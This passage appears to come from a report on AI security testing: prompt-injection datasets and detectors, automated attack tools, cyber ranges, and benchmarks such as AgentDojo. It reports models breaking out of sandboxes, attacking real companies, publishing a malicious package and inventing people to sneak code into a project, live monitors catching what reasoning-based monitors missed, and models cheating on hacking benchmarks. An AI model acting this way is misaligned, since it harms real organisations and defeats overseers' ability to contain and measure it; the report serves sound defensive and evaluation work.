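The collection has far fewer models of the kinds that people now worry about most. Only 194 of the models, about 1 per cent, came from the language-model rounds. Reese and colleagues list speech models, larger language models, reasoning models and agents among the areas the programme did not cover. Large models are expensive to train and store, so filling this gap will cost much more than collecting more hostile emails.

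### Using the data, and the problem of false alarms

One use of an attack dataset is to train a detector for an email assistant. The developer trains the detector on labelled hostile and harmless emails until it separates them well, then tests it on emails from teams whose work was not in the training data. The developer also chooses how suspicious an email must be before the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more ordinary mail.

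The other use is to check that an old weakness has not returned. The developer keeps a file of attacks that once worked and replays it whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. Such a file can reveal weaknesses that smaller collections miss. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails against GPT-5, a model released after the contest, 22.8 per cent succeeded, although the attack success rate on other prompt-injection benchmarks for agents had been at most 0.2 per cent. An adaptive attack may still succeed even if every old attack fails.

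Detectors are harder to use in practice than their test scores suggest, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99.4 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless emails. On a typical day it catches all 10 attacks, but it also flags about 5,000 harmless emails. The share of alarms that are real is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

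where p is the share of emails that are hostile (0.0001), r is the share of attacks caught (0.994) and f is the share of harmless emails flagged (0.05). The answer is about 0.2 per cent, or one real attack in every 500 alarms. Catching the remaining 0.6 per cent of attacks would hardly change this. If the detector instead flagged only 0.01 per cent of harmless emails, it would raise about 10 false alarms a day, and half of all its alarms would be real.

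The email volume is invented, but the two rates come from LLMail-Inject, in which researchers asked a language model to judge each email. The model raised no false alarms on the synthetic emails written for the contest, but it flagged 5 per cent of a sample of 1,000 real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Enron emails were longer and messier, and full of requests to send or forward things. A developer who had tested only on the synthetic emails would have badly underestimated the false-alarm rate on real ones.

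Even 1,000 real emails are too few to show that a detector rarely flags harmless mail. Microsoft's text classifier flagged none of them, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of harmless mail would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same, and it would raise 300 false alarms a day at the company in the example. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, the developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless emails without a false alarm. Those emails should also resemble the mail of the company that will use the detector, and few companies will publish 30,000 of their emails. A public funder may therefore do better to buy harmless data than another set of attacks.

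### Records of techniques and incidents

Defenders also want to know how attackers combine techniques and what they do once they are inside a system. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes the ATT&CK catalogue, which sorts attacks on computer networks by the attacker's aim and method. Its counterpart for attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, covers techniques such as prompt injection and data poisoning, and includes case studies from real incidents and researchers' exercises. The catalogues give companies a common vocabulary, so two of them can recognise that they faced the same kind of attack. But developers need the original emails, logs and files to train a detector, because a description of a technique is not enough.

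Defensive material of this kind is hard to obtain. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, which tests how well language models investigate security incidents, reports that organisations treat their incident data as proprietary. The researchers therefore used online exercises that train junior analysts, and spent six months with a senior practitioner turning the exercises into 25 incidents with 229 questions. An AI agent must examine material such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and work out what the attacker did.

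The training platforms' terms limited what the researchers could share, so they published the scenarios, questions and answers but only linked to the files. Users may have to log in to a platform to download the files, but they don't have to pay, because the researchers chose only exercises that were free or retired. PentestGPT, an earlier project on using language models to break into test systems, relied on current exercises from the platform Hack The Box, all of which required a login and some of which required a paid subscription. If a platform closes or removes an exercise, users lose that part of the benchmark.

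Free exercises also carry a risk of contamination, because people have already published solutions to them. The researchers reworded the scenarios, removed company names and gave the files neutral names to make the exercises harder to recognise. They also tested some models on newer exercises. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly (85 per cent), close to its average of 81 per cent on the main set. This is mildly reassuring, but the newer exercises were few and mostly easy. Researchers must therefore choose between free exercises with public answers and newer ones that other people may have to pay to use.

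The benchmark's second part has 135 network alerts, which the model must sort into real attacks and false alarms. The researchers produced the alerts from two public collections of network traffic, one dating from 2017. Both collections are free to use for research and academic purposes, so a company would need to check its rights before building a product with them. Real attacks make up 41 per cent of the alerts, which makes accuracy easier to measure. For a security team that sees mostly false alarms, a far lower share of the same model's warnings would be correct.

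### What is still missing

The most serious gap is in records of real attacks on AI systems. Competitions show what inventive people do for prizes against a simulated target, but not which methods criminals prefer, how long they persist or what they do after a first success. Gekker and colleagues propose trusted systems through which AI developers, other companies and governments would share threat intelligence, incident reports and lessons. They also want common frameworks for reporting AI security incidents, and an open repository of reliable tools and guidance. These measures would make material easier to collect, but someone would still have to label it, remove private details and obtain permission before outsiders could use it.

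A shared format would help as well. Suppose two companies fall victim to the caterer's email, and one keeps only the email while the other keeps only the log of what its assistant did. Neither can reconstruct the attack in a simulator, and nobody can easily tell that the two incidents were the same. A standard record of an attack would contain, in order, what the attacker sent, what the system did in response, which tools it used and how the defenders found out. It would also name the version of the model, because an attack that works on one version may fail on the next. Companies would have to log these details before an attack, since they can rarely recover them afterwards.

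Datasets in languages other than English are also scarce. In 2024 the review *SafetyPrompts* found a clear shortage of non-English safety datasets and of ones based on natural use. Adding translated attacks without ordinary mail in the same languages would not be enough. Some LLMail-Inject participants switched between languages to get past the defences, while the Enron emails that the researchers used to measure false alarms came from an American company. If a detector's training data contains German mostly in attacks and English mostly in ordinary mail, the detector may learn to treat German itself as suspicious. Everyday mail at a company in Munich would then be blocked more often than at a company in London, and an English-language test would not reveal the problem.

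## How do attack simulators and cyber ranges work?

An attack dataset holds only attacks that someone has already tried. A real attacker who fails will change the wording and try again, so testers also need tools that do the same. For an email assistant, this can be a program that writes hostile emails and delivers them to a mock inbox. To test whether an AI model could break into a company's network, engineers have to build a practice network, called a cyber range.

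### The automated attack loop

An automated attack tool works in a loop. A generator, often a language model, proposes an attack, and the target responds. A judge scores how well the response meets the attacker's aim, and the generator uses the score to write its next attempt. The loop stops when an attack succeeds or the tool reaches its limit on attempts.

In the caterer example, if the calendar does not leave the mock inbox, the judge reports a failure and the generator disguises the hidden instruction differently. The search goes faster if the judge can give partial credit, for example when the assistant mentions the hidden instruction without obeying it. This shows that the assistant read the instruction, which is more useful to the generator than a report of failure alone.

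Garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, mostly performs the first three steps. It sends a model a library of ready-made attacks, several times each, and checks the answers for signs of failure. It then produces a list of weaknesses by type, which suits a routine check after each update. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, can run the whole loop. The tester states an aim, one model writes messages to the target over many turns, and another scores the replies. PyRIT can also translate or encode each message to test whether the altered version gets past a filter that blocks the plain one.

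The judge is often the weak point. As with email detectors, false alarms can outnumber real successes when successes are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 attempts work, a judge that wrongly passes 2 per cent of the failures will add about 20 false successes. The loop makes this worse because the generator builds on whatever scores well, and may end up producing attempts that pass the judge but fail against the target. A program can check whether the calendar left the inbox, but somebody has to decide whether harmful advice would have worked, so testers should check a sample by hand.

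Developers use what they find to train their models. OpenAI used intensive automated red teaming to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model's score against known jailbreaks does not reliably predict how well it will resist new ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

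### What a cyber range contains

Most cyber ranges run on virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers. One server can host many of them, and engineers can return each to its original state after a run. Engineers connect the machines into smaller networks, or subnets, as a company would, and usually add weaknesses such as an outdated program or a password left in a file. The range also needs a goal that a computer can check, such as retrieving a secret from a database that only an intruder could open.

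Logs of commands and connections show how far an unsuccessful attack got and whether a successful one took a route the designers expected. The range also has to be isolated so that attacks cannot reach real companies.

AISI started by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges, but Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began building its own ranges with varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. SpecterOps, a security company, helped. Its page *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and a hosting service that can run several ranges at once. Many tests need that capacity because ten attempts by one model require either ten identical networks or one network that is reset after each attempt.

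### Training defenders

Ranges can train defenders as well as measure attackers, and developers can also train attacking models on them. The FBI, for example, trains agents in a replica town it built in Huntsville, Alabama, with houses, a hospital, a power company and 200 servers. *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the town simulates ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the victim pays.

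Software defenders that learn by trial and error may need thousands of exercises, far too many to run on a cyber range. The CAGE challenges, public competitions run since 2021 by defence researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, instead use a simpler, free simulator called CybORG. In the second challenge, the attacker tries to get from ordinary users' computers to a server that runs the organisation's operations. At each turn the defender can inspect a machine, remove a malicious program, set up a decoy or restore a machine from a clean copy.

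The defender loses points for every turn in which the attacker controls a machine, and 10 points whenever the attacker disrupts the operations server. It also loses one point each time it restores a machine, because this interrupts whoever is using it. Without that penalty, a defender could score well by restoring machines constantly, which would make a real network unusable.

CybORG can run so many exercises because it reduces each machine to a short list of facts, such as which programs are running and who controls it. That simplicity limits what a defender can learn. The second CAGE challenge has two scripted attackers, one that heads straight for the operations server and one that takes over whatever it can on the way. A defender may learn to stop these two and then fail against an attacker who behaves differently. Real alerts are also more ambiguous than the simulator's. A good CAGE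 score therefore justifies testing a defender on a range with real software, but not installing it at a hospital.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known early range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attacker starts with access to the network but no passwords, and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI counts 32 steps in the attack and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

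Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32 steps of the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time. GPT-5.5 then completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

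Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because a model that stops at step 31 has done much better than one that stops at step 3. Scores also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), and Mythos Preview was still improving up to that limit.

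Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's results for a newer version in May, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", a range based on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

These ranges were easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. AISI had left a route for the models to find, nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI warned in its first report on Mythos Preview that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the best models.

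### Zero Energy

AISI built "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately include a route for an attacker. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and expected it to remain difficult for some time.

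The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but might have with more time or different prompting.

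Both Astra models always succeeded, so they can be compared only on speed and cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which limits what the result means for real companies. Members of the public could not expect the same help from the released versions. That protection may be temporary, because downloadable models have been only months behind the leading ones and their users can often remove the safeguards.

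The range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore cannot show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access. The red-teaming company Irregular did test evasion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of the evasion challenges, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Models may be getting better at breaking into networks without getting much better at hiding in them.

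A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so although they had no login details, they effectively started with a foothold inside the company. The result is therefore good evidence that they can take over a network from within, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search.

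The result is still not reassuring. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI believes the models can probably do more than the test showed.

### Five months to build, $50 to solve

The test took five months to build, and the model's fastest run took five hours. No human attackers took the test, so the comparison doesn't show that the model was faster than they would have been, as some news coverage implied. It is more useful for working out who should pay for ranges.

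With invented figures for staffing and pay, five specialists at $15,000 a month each would cost $375,000 over five months. That would pay for a model to attempt the range more than 2,200 times at the median cost of $168. These sums leave out hosting and supervision, but building the range would still cost far more than a typical set of 12 runs. If several institutes need a range like this, they could save a lot by sharing one.

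The saving is smaller if the range goes out of date quickly. Zero Energy can no longer separate the strongest models by success rate, although it could still show when weaker or downloadable models catch up. A harder replacement may cost more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, a testing company, was considering a benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

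### When the attack leaves the range

Testers tell a model to break into systems and often turn off the safeguards that would stop it, so they rely on isolation to protect everyone else. That isolation failed in several ways in 2026.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) through a previously unknown flaw while attempting ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws on its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal research model was mainly responsible, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier.

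Anthropic's models did not have to break out. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, all in environments built by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three to come to light:

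- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

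In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first called these mainly operational failures, since the models had been told that their environment was simulated. By September, it had changed its view, having found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Prompt instructions are therefore not an adequate replacement for closing the connection to real systems.

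The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, after deliberately giving models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs in July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

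Faulty tasks contributed to both AISI's and Anthropic's incidents. Some of AISI's prompts misled agents into believing that no permitted solution existed. One of Anthropic's models looked for targets online when it could not reach the intended one. An out-of-date or broken range can be dangerous as well as inaccurate, so funders have another reason to pay for upkeep.

### Better containment

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model. Before each evaluation, testers should check the sandbox, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. The prompt should specify which systems the model may attack. It should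 instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet access. During the run, a monitor should watch the model's actions and network traffic and end the exercise if the model goes beyond the permitted limits.

The monitor needs independent evidence of what is happening. Anthropic tried out new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. At AISI, the first warning came from unusual network traffic.

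Cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic, because human attackers use the internet constantly. AISI turned off access for Zero Energy and says it will now require a specific justification for allowing it. The loss of realism seems acceptable while testers are still learning how to supervise these models, but scores may understate what an attacker with an ordinary internet connection could do.

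### Would a shared range be safer?

A university group probably lacks the staff to test a sandbox for weeks or watch every run. A professionally run range could do both, and could fix a fault once for all its users. It would also concentrate many dangerous tests in one place.

Suppose ten groups each run 100 tests a year, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of leaving a connection open and exposing all that year's tests. On average, 50 tests are exposed a year. If the groups move to one shared facility with the same 5 per cent chance, the average is still 50, but a failure exposes 1,000 tests about every 20 years instead of 100 tests about every two years. Sharing lowers the average only if the facility is less likely to fail than the separate groups were. With a 1 per cent chance of failure, the average would drop to 10 tests a year.

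The 2026 incidents are not encouraging, since they involved professionals at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI. But nobody knows how often smaller groups have similar failures. Anthropic had to search 141,006 runs to find its first three incidents, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. A small laboratory might therefore never discover that it had the same problem.

Testing is also fairly concentrated. Irregular built the environments in which all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred, tests OpenAI's models and helped build AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. A publicly funded range would give testers another supplier and might make them less vulnerable to one company's mistakes.

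Concentration can also distort results. If ten institutes had used the same copy of Zero Energy, its misconfiguration would have affected all their scores. A shared facility could reduce both dangers by giving each user an isolated copy and paying an outside team to check the isolation and the tasks. It should also publish its failures, because disclosure can prompt others to look for their own. Anthropic looked for its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it found four.

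## What do security benchmarks measure, and how long do they last?

Once a simulator works safely, testers still have to turn its logs into a number that people can interpret. For a system under attack, that number is usually the attack success rate. The earlier example of an email sent five times used a formula that works for any number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

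1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An assistant that resists 99 per cent of hostile emails therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of obeying at least one of the next hundred.

### Why the formula is only a guide

Real attack attempts are rarely independent of one another. Contest data in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* cover 4,508 people who made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 per cent of those attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, anyone who made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others probably gave up early, but skill matters too, and somebody who finds a wording that works can use it again.

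The formula overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps resending an email the model ignores, and understates the danger from one who learns from each failure. Testers should therefore measure success within k attempts directly. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, report that automated attacks on GPT-5 had a success rate of about 5 per cent, but 30 per cent within four attempts. Four attempts with a 5 per cent chance each could reach 20 per cent at most, so the two figures must measure different things.

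Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites results from WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, in which attackers diverted the agent in 17 to 86 per cent of cases but got it to finish their whole task in at most 16 per cent. The completion rate is a better guide to the damage today. More capable agents are more likely to complete the attacker's task once diverted, so the diversion rate gives some warning of what could happen as agents improve.

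A model can get a low attack success rate by doing very little, and an assistant that refuses to open any mail is an extreme case. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attack succeeded under the default instructions. In the logs, the model often put off vaguely worded financial actions, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification. Benchmarks should therefore report refusals of harmless requests as well as completed tasks, but not all do. WASP records only whether the attack succeeds, as *Heads of Security* (2026) points out.

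### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, was designed to measure both usefulness and security. It has four simulated settings: an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each test case pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks how many appointments there are today, while the attacker hides text in something the agent reads, instructing it to send a security code to an outside address.

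A short program compares the mailboxes, calendars and accounts before and after the run to check whether the user and the attacker each got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use an AI judge because hidden instructions that fool the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo produces three scores: the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. Researchers sometimes define the second differently. Debenedetti and colleagues counted a task as completed under attack only if the attack had no side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a defence, counts the user's task and the attacker's separately, so an assistant that summarises the user's email correctly but also leaks their calendar raises both the task completion score and the attack success rate.

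The set of cases also grew, from 629 in the first version to 949 in the version used in *SecOPD*. All the additions are in the office setting, which went from 240 cases to 560 and now makes up 59 per cent of the total instead of 38. The same model would therefore get a worse overall score on the newer version if it is unusually weak in that setting.

In 2024 the best models completed less than 66 per cent of the tasks even without an attack. Recent models complete around 90 per cent, but the rate at which attacks succeed against them varies widely. The table takes scores from Hofer and colleagues and three other sources. *AutoDojo* (2026) adds attacks that adapt to the defence. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) puts the same attack in two different places. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) is Meta's report on a model that runs on a home computer.

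| System | Attack | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Fixed wording | Under 10% | *AutoDojo* |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter | Fixed wording | 0% | *AutoDojo* |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter | Adaptive | 8.2% | *AutoDojo* |
| GPT-5 | Automated search | About 5% | Hofer and colleagues |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed wording, in a tool's output | 8.8% | Sakib and colleagues |
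| Gemini-3-Flash | Same wording, in the tool's description | 74.6% | Sakib and colleagues |
| Muse Glimmer | Up to five tries | 28.4% | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Up to five tries | 40.3% | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |

These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the attacks differ. The two rows for Gemini-3-Flash show how much the type of attack matters. An attacker who supplies a tool can hide instructions in its description, the text that tells the agent what the tool does. Gemini-3-Flash was more vulnerable to instructions hidden there than to instructions in tool outputs. GPT-4.1 had the opposite weakness, with a rate of 54.9 per cent for tool outputs and 6.8 per cent for descriptions. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models, and in 35 of the 78 possible pairs, the model with the higher rate changed when the attack moved between tool outputs and descriptions.

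For most of those models, however, testing only tool outputs missed little risk. The worse of the two rates was typically only 1.4 percentage points above the rate for outputs. The second test matters most to a company that installs other people's tools.

Scores can also get worse from one release to the next. xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) gives AgentDojo attack success rates of 5 per cent and 1 per cent for two versions of the model. Five months later, the *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) gives 33 per cent. The newer model may be more vulnerable to attack, or xAI may have used a stronger attack, since AgentDojo lets testers choose the attack.

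### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro when it was protected by the filter in the table succeeded more often than the fixed attack did on the unfiltered model, although the filter seems to stop the fixed attack completely. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent, so a company that relied on the fixed test would give up a lot of usefulness for less protection than it expected.

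Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, but most failed against attackers who adapted to them. The developers' tests were fixed and consisted largely of attacks that had worked on earlier models, so developers knew which attacks to block.

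Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A company cannot tell from their results how many criminals would make the effort. FAR.AI, a research organisation, addresses this by estimating what an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak estimated to cost less than $14,000. A buyer can compare that figure with what an attacker stands to gain, although a cleverer attacker might find a cheaper method.

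A fixed benchmark can show that a defence is weak, but a good score is not enough to show that the defence is strong. *AgentDrift* cites a study in which one simple filter reduced attack success to zero on four public benchmarks. The researchers concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening. A static set of attacks may soon be useful only for catching old mistakes. The simulated inbox and tools last longer, so it makes sense for funders to budget from the start for regular rounds of new attacks.

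New attacks make it harder to compare scores over time. A model may score worse than last year's only because the attacks have improved. Testers can check this by running last year's model against the new attacks, if its developer still offers it.

Results also depend on the quality of the attacker. Hofer and colleagues found that more capable models wrote more effective attacks, while models with safety training sometimes refused to write any. Attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5. A university that can use only small models, or commercial ones that refuse, may therefore underestimate the risk. Skilled people can fill part of the gap, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents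 takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

### Contamination, cheating and judge error

Contamination can be deliberate, when a developer trains on test material to raise the score, or accidental, when a developer collects the material along with the rest of the web. In a test of hacking skill, a contaminated model may reproduce a memorized solution to a task it couldn't otherwise have solved. In a test of prompt injection, it may have learned to resist one well-known wording but still follow a paraphrase. Testers can check for contamination with newer tasks, as *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* did.

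A model can also find the answers during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and examined every run. Some models searched the web for published solutions or read the answer from the test system's files. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved 26.1 per cent without cheating.

Dreadnode then told the models not to cheat, and in a third version of the test threatened them with automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions. Four cheated more when warned. Dreadnode ran each combination of model, task and instruction only once, for 1,518 runs in total, so the results for individual models are uncertain. AISI also caught all five of the leading models it checked cheating on cyber tasks,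 according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Putting the answers out of reach and checking the logs should work better than asking models to be honest.

Judge error also makes it harder to compare the safest systems. If a judge wrongly counts 2 per cent of failed attacks as successes, a system with a true attack success rate of 20 per cent appears to have a rate of 21.6 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. But two systems with true rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent appear to have rates of about 3.0 and 2.5 per cent, so they look almost the same even though attacks succeed twice as often against the first.

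### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic described Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, as saturated after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of them, but that Anthropic had not reported a check for cheating. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95 per cent, companies may be training on the benchmark. High scores may also mean that the models have become very capable. Whatever the cause, the benchmark can no longer be used to rank the leading models, but network defenders have reason to worry only if the scores reflect real skill.

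Tests of resistance to attack saturate when hardly any attacks succeed. A system that resists all 949 AgentDojo cases could still have a true attack success rate of about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real uncertainty is greater because the cases reuse the same tasks and often the same attack wording.

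### How long will a test last?

AISI's research on hacking skill gives funders a rough way to estimate how soon a new test will saturate. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its narrow cyber tasks. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

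In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

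If the time horizon is now h hours, the hardest task takes a human H hours and the horizon doubles every D months, the test will last about

D × log₂(H / h) months

Suppose models can manage one-hour tasks and the hardest test takes 20 hours. The length of task they can manage would have to double about 4.3 times (log₂ 20) to reach 20 hours, which would take about 35 months at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one.

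Both figures could easily be too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 16-minute time horizon. Reaching 20 hours from there requires 6.2 doublings, which at the faster rate would take 29 months, until early 2028. But by May 2026 a version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour range, in 6 of 10 attempts. This comparison is rough, because 60 per cent is below the 80 per cent threshold and a range differs from a set of separate tasks. AISI also allowed 40 times as many tokens on the range as it does when calculating time horizons.

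That limit is a reason for caution, because attackers can spend more. AISI uses it to keep results comparable over time, and without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. If a larger budget lets models manage four-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks, the task length has to double only 2.3 more times to reach the 20-hour test, which would take 11 months at the faster rate.

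A test can also stop being informative before models master its hardest task if it has very few hard tasks. AISI has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

The time spent building a test also shortens its useful life. If the 20-hour test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, models will have improved by more than one doubling before anyone uses it. It would then last about 15 months at the faster rate.

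The estimate can also be too low, if some tasks are much harder for AI than for people or if progress slows.

Making the test harder is an expensive way to extend its life. Increasing the hardest task from 20 hours to 40 extends the test's life by one doubling time, or 4.7 months at the faster rate. Another 4.7 months would require an 80-hour task. If building costs rise in proportion to task length, each extension costs as much as the whole test did before it. A funder may do better to plan for frequent replacements than to try to build a test that lasts for years.

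### The cost of testing

Running the tests is also becoming harder. Axios reported in July 2026 that longer tests used so much computing power that they were becoming prohibitively expensive. Some outside testers had only days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they had before. Several often shared one connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they could not run large tests in the time available.

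Limits on access matter more when testers repeat each attack. Running each of AgentDojo's 949 cases 100 times takes 94,900 runs. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents a run, this would cost $9,490 per model, which many laboratories could afford. But if the developer allowed only 10 runs a minute, the test would take more than six and a half days, which might be longer than the tester had. If so, more money for computing would not help unless the developer also gave more access.

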